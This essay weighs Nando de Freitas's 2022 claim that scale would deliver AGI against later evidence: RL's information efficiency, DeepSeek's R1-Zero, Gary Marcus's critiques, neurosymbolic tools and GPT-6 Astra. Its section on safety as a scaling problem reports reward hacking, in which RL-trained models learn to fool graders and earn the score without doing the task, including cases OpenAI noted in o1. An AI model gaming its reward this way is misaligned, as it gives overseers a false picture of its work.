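In pretraining, a model learns from every token. Each token provides at most about 16 bits of information, and by Ord's estimate about 3 bits once the model predicts well. In RL on a task with a right answer, the model may write 10,000 tokens and then learn only whether its answer was right. That result provides at most one bit, or at most 0.0001 bits per token, and less if the model nearly always succeeds or nearly always fails. For tasks that take a million tokens, the figure is a hundred times lower. Ord estimates that RL is between 1,000 and 1,000,000 times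 less information-efficient than pretraining, and the gap widens as developers train models on longer tasks.

DeepSeek's figures allow a rough check of Ord's range. R1-Zero's training made 512 attempts per step, or about 5.3 million in total. Each was graded right or wrong, which gives at most one bit per attempt, or 5.3 million bits overall. Pretraining on 14.8 trillion tokens at 3 bits each would supply about 44 trillion bits. Per unit of compute, RL therefore supplied roughly 300,000 times less information than pretraining, which is within Ord's range.

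The same calculation also shows a problem with Ord's argument, because those 5.3 million bits, which would fit in less than a megabyte, raised R1-Zero's AIME score from 15.6% to 77.9%. Ord anticipates this objection and grants that his figures are upper limits on what a model could learn, not measurements of what it does learn. He also grants that partial credit could provide more than one bit per attempt, and that some bits are worth far more than others. For example, whether an answer is correct matters more than the exact wording of a forum comment.

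Ord thinks reinforcement learning succeeds by making systems much better at the tasks they are trained on, without improving them broadly. DeepMind's early game-playing programs, for example, became superhuman at one game but learned little that helped with another. He expects reasoning models to improve most in the subjects that laboratories choose to train them on, and to gain fewer unplanned abilities than GPT-3 and GPT-4 did.

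The evidence on breadth is mixed. o1 beat GPT-4o in 54 of 57 subjects on the MMLU exam, but OpenAI found that people did not prefer o1's preview version for some writing tasks. R1-Zero did well on graduate-level science questions but was limited at writing. Cheng and colleagues trained two models on the same 48,000 mathematical problems. Both improved at mathematics, but on many tasks in other fields, one improved while the other got worse. Ord is right that breadth no longer comes automatically, at least in models of this size. But his prediction is about RL alone, and developers can add new subjects to RL or go back to improving pretraining, as OpenAI did in 2026.

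### Speed and memory

Reasoning models made two other items on de Freitas's list more important than they seemed in 2022. The first is "faster at sampling". A model generates one token at a time, so an answer of 65,536 tokens, the limit late in R1-Zero's training, would take about 22 minutes at 50 tokens a second. Slow sampling also delays training, because RL cannot learn from an attempt until the model has finished it. Khatri and colleagues saved a good deal of compute by having some processors continue generating attempts while others updated the network.

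The second is "smarter memory". One of R1-Zero's longest answers would have filled Gato's memory 64 times over. Late in R1-Zero's training, DeepSeek doubled the length limit from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens, and accuracy jumped. With ordinary attention, a text 64 times longer needs about 4,096 times as much computation to relate its tokens to one another, so efficient memory is close to a precondition for long reasoning.

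De Freitas had named S4 as an example of the research needed here. S4 replaces attention with a running summary of fixed size, which it updates as each token arrives. The computation it needs grows in proportion to the length of the text rather than to its square, but the summary cannot keep everything. Some open models, including Nvidia's Nemotron 3 and IBM's Granite 4.0, combine attention with descendants of S4, of which Mamba is the best known. OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish the designs of their leading models, so it is not publicly known whether any of those use them in 2026. DeepSeek achieved long reasoning without S4, using a form of attention that needs less computation. De Freitas was right about the problem, and S4 turned out to be one of several solutions.

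### Safety as a scaling problem

"Safer" was second on de Freitas's list, after "bigger". Reed and colleagues had warned that the safety of AGI might become harder to ensure with agents that can act in many kinds of body. Reasoning models raised a more immediate problem, because they are trained with RL, which rewards whatever scores well. A model can therefore learn to get the score without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking.

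This limits how far RL can scale. DeepSeek avoided using a neural network to grade R1-Zero's reasoning because it had seen models learn to fool such graders during large-scale training. When training the later DeepSeek-R1, it did use learned graders for qualities like helpfulness, which no simple rule can check, but only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because longer training risked the same problem. Guo and colleagues call RL on tasks without a reliable grader an open challenge, and much of what people do at work consists of such tasks.

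More reasoning has made models safer in some ways. OpenAI reported that o1-preview responded safely to 93.4% of a set of difficult harmful requests, compared with 71.4% for GPT-4o. OpenAI also mentioned "interesting instances of reward hacking" in the same announcement.

OpenAI attributed the model's safer responses to teaching it safety rules and how to reason about them. Better reasoning helped the model apply the rules, but OpenAI still had to teach it those rules, so de Freitas was right to list safety as separate work.

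### Where the first reasoning models fell short

The reasoning models of 2024 and early 2025 were uneven in roughly the way Ord describes. The finished DeepSeek-R1 ranked above 96% of human competitors on Codeforces, a site for programming contests. On software engineering tasks, it was not much better than DeepSeek-V3, a model built on the same pretrained network. Guo and colleagues explain that they had done little RL on these tasks because testing the results takes a long time, which slows training. This is weak evidence of a lasting limit, because the obstacle was testing time, which they expected to reduce in later versions.

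OpenAI trained a version of o1 further on programming and tested it on the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics. With the 50 submissions allowed per problem, it ranked in the 49th percentile. With 10,000, it scored above the gold-medal threshold. The model could therefore write programs good enough for a gold medal, but it could not yet reliably select them from its attempts.

o1's skill at contests also did not carry over fully to other kinds of reasoning. ARC Prize, which runs a test of abstract puzzles called ARC-AGI, found that o1 earned only modest scores there, and asked what could explain the massive difference from its results on AIME.

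## How have de Freitas and his critics described the claim since?

De Freitas does not seem to have returned to the claim in public. Marcus, his most persistent critic, has described it more and more narrowly. Sutskever and Sutton, who de Freitas had said were right, no longer expect larger language models alone to produce AGI, but the approaches they now favor are mostly compatible with the broad reading of the claim.

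### De Freitas's own account

De Freitas does not appear to have retracted the claim or said that it has been proved right. The closest he has come to a later statement is an interview that Microsoft AI published in January 2025, four months after he joined. He called AI "the most transformative thing that humanity has experienced since language". He also said that he had started training neural networks more than 30 years earlier to find out what intelligence is, and that he still thought understanding it and using it wisely was the most important thing to do. The interviewer did not ask about scaling or AGI, so his silence on them is weak evidence that he changed his mind.

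His work since then fits the broad reading. He told the interviewer that his team works on perception and generation, from understanding the content of an image to generating "a fully interactive movie or game". This is work on "more modalities", just as ReST was work on "on/offline" learning. But he could work on these problems without still believing that solving them will deliver AGI.

### The people he called right

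Sutskever left OpenAI in 2024 and founded Safe Superintelligence. *Is deep learning actually hitting a wall*, a newsletter article, describes him as perhaps the most influential proponent of the scaling hypothesis, which is why his later remarks drew so much attention. In November 2025 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that 2012 to 2020 had been an age of research, 2020 to 2025 had been an age of scaling, and another age of research would start in 2026, give or take a few years. He had made similar comments before, according to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025).

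Whatcott (2025), in *We've Crossed the AGI Humility Threshold*, quotes Sutskever, who doubted that another hundredfold increase in scale would make everything different, so it was "back to the age of research again, just with big computers". Whatcott concludes that Sutskever had walked back the idea that scaling leads to AGI. That is true on the narrow reading, because it implies that a hundredfold increase should matter a great deal.

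Sutskever's remark is consistent with the broad reading. De Freitas had also called for research, in the second post of his thread, and he wanted it done on large networks. The two would disagree only if the missing idea is not on de Freitas's list, which Sutskever's remark leaves open. Sutskever's dates are harder to judge. OpenAI's pretraining loss began to fall much faster in early 2026, just when he expected the age of scaling to be over. He called the end too early if gw is right that OpenAI was mostly catching up on size, but his timing was very good if better methods were responsible.

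Sutton went further in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Richard Sutton* (September 2025), arguing that large language models are a dead end. As Patel summarizes the argument, these models cannot learn on the job, so however much developers scale them, they will need a new architecture that can. Such a system would not need a special training phase because it would learn as it went, as people and animals do. In a conversation with Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton objected to the term "continual learning" because, he argued, all learning is continual.

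This contradicts the narrow reading, since no increase in size would make a fixed model learn from its work. It contradicts the broad reading less clearly. De Freitas's list included "on/offline", and learning from fresh experience is the "online" half. He also expected new architectures, since he gave S4 as an example. But in the thread he was defending Gato, which learned entirely by imitation in a separate training phase. If AGI comes from a system with no such phase, de Freitas could point to "online" on his list, but Sutton would deserve far more of the credit.

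Marcus welcomed Sutton as an ally, writing in *Game over for pure LLMs* that Sutton now sounded exactly like him. He acknowledged, though, that they agreed more about the problems than about the solutions. Both want world models, which are internal models of how an environment works and how actions change it. Sutton puts more weight on reinforcement learning, and Marcus on neurosymbolic methods and innate constraints. Their disagreement is larger than this difference in emphasis suggests. Sutton told Nature, in remarks that Scientific American also carried, that the bitter lesson still applies to today's AI and that adding a symbolic, more hand-crafted element is "probably a mistake".

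Yann LeCun, another pioneer of neural networks, went through a similar change. When Marcus argued in March 2022 that deep learning was hitting a wall, LeCun, then Meta's AI chief, replied that neither AI nor cars with AI driving assistance were hitting walls. By the end of that year, according to Marcus, LeCun had fully come round to a critique of language models very similar to his own. But Scientific American reports that LeCun has also called neurosymbolic approaches "incompatible" with neural-network learning. Like Sutton, he accepts much of Marcus's criticism but rejects his solution. Both are therefore closer to the broad reading than Marcus suggests when he talks of converts.

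### How Marcus retold the claim

In May 2022 Marcus granted that de Freitas knew bigger models would not be enough. In October he complained that de Freitas had never replied, and summarised his view as the belief that AI "just needs more data, more efficiencies, bigger servers", which covers three of the eight items on de Freitas's list. Marcus called the view scaling maximalism, which he defined as the idea that AGI might come from larger scale without fundamental innovation.

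In a February 2025 commentary for Fortune, *The most underreported and important story in AI right now*, Marcus (2025) argued that pure scaling had failed. He described the hypothesis as the idea that AGI could be reached "simply by adding more and more data and GPUs" (the processors that train AI models), and gave de Freitas as an example of someone sure of it. His quotation of the thread shortened the list again, stopping at "compute efficient" and replacing the rest with "[etc]".

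The Next Web's *DeepMind researcher claims new Gato AI could lead to AGI* gives the full text. Marcus's quotation in Fortune left out faster sampling, smarter memory, more modalities, innovative data and on/offline learning. "INNOVATIVE DATA" was the only item de Freitas had written in capitals. Marcus also left out the second post, which called for research. The missing items matter because much of the progress by then came from reasoning models, which fit them better than the items he kept.

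Marcus's article works better as a criticism of the industry than of de Freitas. He quoted the Stanford Natural Language Processing group, which read OpenAI's latest plans as an admission that scaling up was no longer working. OpenAI's flat pretraining losses from those years support that reading. Marcus's own main example was Grok 3, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI. It had 15 times the compute of Grok 2, but its output to Marcus described an earthquake in Montana that had never happened, and it could not label the basic parts of a bicycle. More compute had not eliminated such errors, but Marcus did not measure whether they had become rarer, as the narrow reading predicts.

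He was also sceptical of reasoning models. He thought that longer reasoning would help for a while on some problems, but that developers were showing it off on mathematics and code because they could produce large amounts of checked data in those fields. Ord made a similar argument later that year, and it is still a good one. Marcus's remark that companies were making only "mild improvements" has not held up well.

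By September 2025 Marcus felt that he had won. The idea that scaling language models would not lead to AGI "has gone mainstream", he wrote in a post that Mind Matters (2025) quotes. In October, he used de Freitas's slogan to argue the opposite in *Game over. AGI is not imminent* (Marcus, 2025). Part of his evidence was that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had just debunked an OpenAI researcher's exaggerated claims about mathematics. A year later OpenAI released hundreds of new mathematical results from an internal model.

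The change in mood was real, but it did not last. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines* describes how short forecasts for AGI spread after the first reasoning models, how opinion swung back toward longer ones in the second half of 2025, and how many experts suddenly began predicting an imminent intelligence explosion in early 2026. These forecasts concern when AGI will arrive, and someone can expect it soon while agreeing with Marcus that size alone won't deliver it. Still, de Freitas's claim had no deadline, so the fact that a view became more popular during one slow half-year is poor evidence about it.

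Marcus has never said that AGI is impossible or that language models are useless. At a conference in December 2025 he called them a "dress rehearsal" for AGI (Axios, *Gary Marcus says LLMs are a "dress rehearsal" for AGI*, 2025). That month he also repeated his conclusion from May 2022 that AI researchers should learn from how people reason and acquire concepts. His financial warnings about price wars, high training costs and elusive profits go back to August 2023 (Marcus, *The great Generative AI unraveling*, 2026). They are a separate argument, because a technology could lose money for its investors and still lead to AGI.

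### What counts as scaling?

Some researchers conclude from the same years that scaling worked. In *RL for LLMs*, slides for a Stanford course, Noam Brown (2026), who works on reasoning at OpenAI, attributes AI's progress since 2019 "primarily" to scaling data and compute. He presents reasoning models as a new way to scale. He says the cost of training had grown rapidly, but a ChatGPT answer without reasoning still cost less than a penny, so there was plenty of room to spend more on each answer.

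Marcus says nearly the opposite. At the World Science Festival he said that most of the progress of the last couple of years had come from "other stuff", above all the harness. A harness is the software that passes information to a model, runs its code and carries out its actions. Marcus considers the harness symbolic AI because it consists of loops, conditional rules and code interpreters that people designed.

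Part of the disagreement is about what counts as scaling. Brown includes extra computation during an answer, while Marcus reserves the term for making models and datasets larger. The evidence from DeepSeek favours Brown on one point. The harness cannot explain R1-Zero's gain on the AIME contest, because the model had no code interpreter there.

However, Brown's own history of computer poker fits poorly with the narrow reading. He recalls that an annual contest between research laboratories' poker programs turned into a competition to scale up models. In 2015 his team at Carnegie Mellon University played its program, Claudico, against four top professionals over 80,000 hands and lost. Scaling existing methods had been enough to compete with other programs but not with the best human players. If Brown is right, scaling has succeeded since then partly because researchers kept finding new things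 to scale, which is closer to de Freitas's list than to his slogan.

### The dispute over symbols

In 2022 de Freitas said that symbols were tools that big networks could create and use. Marcus responded by pointing out that DALL-E 2 misplaced cubes in its images. Language models have since become very good at writing and running code, which both sides can present as a success for their view.

In *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI*, Marcus (2025) argued that the leading laboratories were quietly adopting methods they had spent a decade disparaging. In May 2026, Marcus (2026) called their use of harnesses and neurosymbolic tools "absolute vindication" of 30 years of argument. *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic* (Belle and Marcus, 2026) makes the scholarly case for neurosymbolic AI and describes the field as a "broad church" with many possible designs.

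If neurosymbolic AI includes any network that calls a code interpreter, it is hard to distinguish from what de Freitas described. Marcus's position has also shifted. In 2022 he held that networks handled symbols badly, and he now treats systems that handle them well as proof that he was right. The two positions are consistent only if the symbolic tools do something the network cannot, which depends on which part of the system does the reasoning.

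OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, scored 63% on ARC-AGI-3, a test in which a player has to work out the rules of unfamiliar puzzle environments. With a different harness, it scored 99%. ARC Prize found that the model wrote itself compact symbolic notes on each environment, recording the positions and lengths of mechanisms and which control did what. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, found this "extraordinarily vindicating", though the model invented the notation itself, which is almost exactly what de Freitas had said large networks could do.

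The gain from the harness is better evidence for Marcus, though how to interpret it depends on what the harness did. Passing the model's own notes from one turn to the next would be a form of memory, which was on de Freitas's list. A harness that planned the moves by fixed rules would be symbolic AI in Marcus's sense.

Mathematics offers a sharper test of the claim. In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Anthropic's model Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. They used Lean, a language for writing proofs as computer code. Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows from earlier ones by fixed logical rules. They also used mathlib, a library of more than two million lines of mathematics that volunteers have written for Lean over many years.

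Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude*, called the result "truly, genuinely amazing" and stressed how much it owed to Lean, mathlib and Alpöge's months of guidance. His side can fairly say that nobody could trust a 250,000-page proof without a symbolic checker, and that mathlib is human knowledge entered by hand, which Sutton's "bitter lesson" essay advised researchers to do without. De Freitas's side can reply that Lean mostly checks arguments rather than producing them, and that nobody credits it with the ideas of the mathematicians who use it.

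Because Alpöge steered the work, this proof can't show what a network would do alone. OpenAI's release of October 2026 comes closer to showing that, since the company attributed the results to an internal model. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who counted 372 papers, wrote in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that he knew of no direct practical uses for them but expected mathematicians who understood their "clever new ideas" to find some.

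Marcus (2026), in *Brief remark on OpenAI's giant math drop*, asked whether the model had written each proof in one go, with Lean checking it afterwards, or had gone back and forth with Lean. OpenAI had not said. If the model wrote each proof in one go, the reasoning took place in the network and Lean was a tool, as de Freitas described. If it went back and forth, Lean's rejections guided the search and Marcus could credit the symbolic side with more of the result, though the network still had to come up with each new attempt.

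On the evidence so far, de Freitas was right that large networks can create and use symbols, and Marcus was right that external symbolic tools would matter a great deal. The results give much less support to Marcus's case for innate constraints, because Lean and mathlib are external tools that the model learned to use.

### Has AGI arrived?

When GPT-6 Astra came out, OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman claimed that it was AGI. Marcus disagreed. He thought the model was a genuine advance, but wrote that success on ARC-AGI, despite the test's name, does not prove general intelligence. He expected Astra to do best where a program can check the answers and to have many problems with open-ended real-world tasks. He also challenged OpenAI to try Astra on ten tasks from a bet he had made with AI policy researcher Miles Brundage at the end of 2024. As far as Marcus knew, no AI had yet managed any of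 them.

The answer depends heavily on the definition of AGI. Greene's test is whether a system can learn new things without prior training. Astra has a strong case on that test because it beat human performance on 96% of the levels in ARC-AGI-3. Sutton would want the system to keep learning and retain what it learns, which is a harder standard. Fortune's definition requires evidence from a wide range of ordinary work, which even difficult puzzles and proofs cannot supply. Marcus has often said that AGI must also be reliable enough to trust.

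Marcus's argument about the Riemann hypothesis is weaker. He wrote that if AGI had arrived, Claude would not have needed a human mathematician to guide it. But no mathematician had proved the hypothesis in more than 160 years, with or without help, so a system could fail to prove it alone and still match people at most tasks. Marcus also compared the result to the chess computer Deep Blue's victory over Garry Kasparov in 1997, which did not generalise to much else. Deep Blue could only play chess, whereas Claude is a general model that also writes software and prose. The comparison holds only for the method, and only if checking proofs in Lean turns out to have no good equivalent in fields such as medicine or business.

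Even if Brockman were right about Astra, which version of de Freitas's claim had come true would depend on how much of Astra's ability came from size and how much from new data, training methods and the software around the model. Marcus complained in September that outsiders knew little about how the system works.
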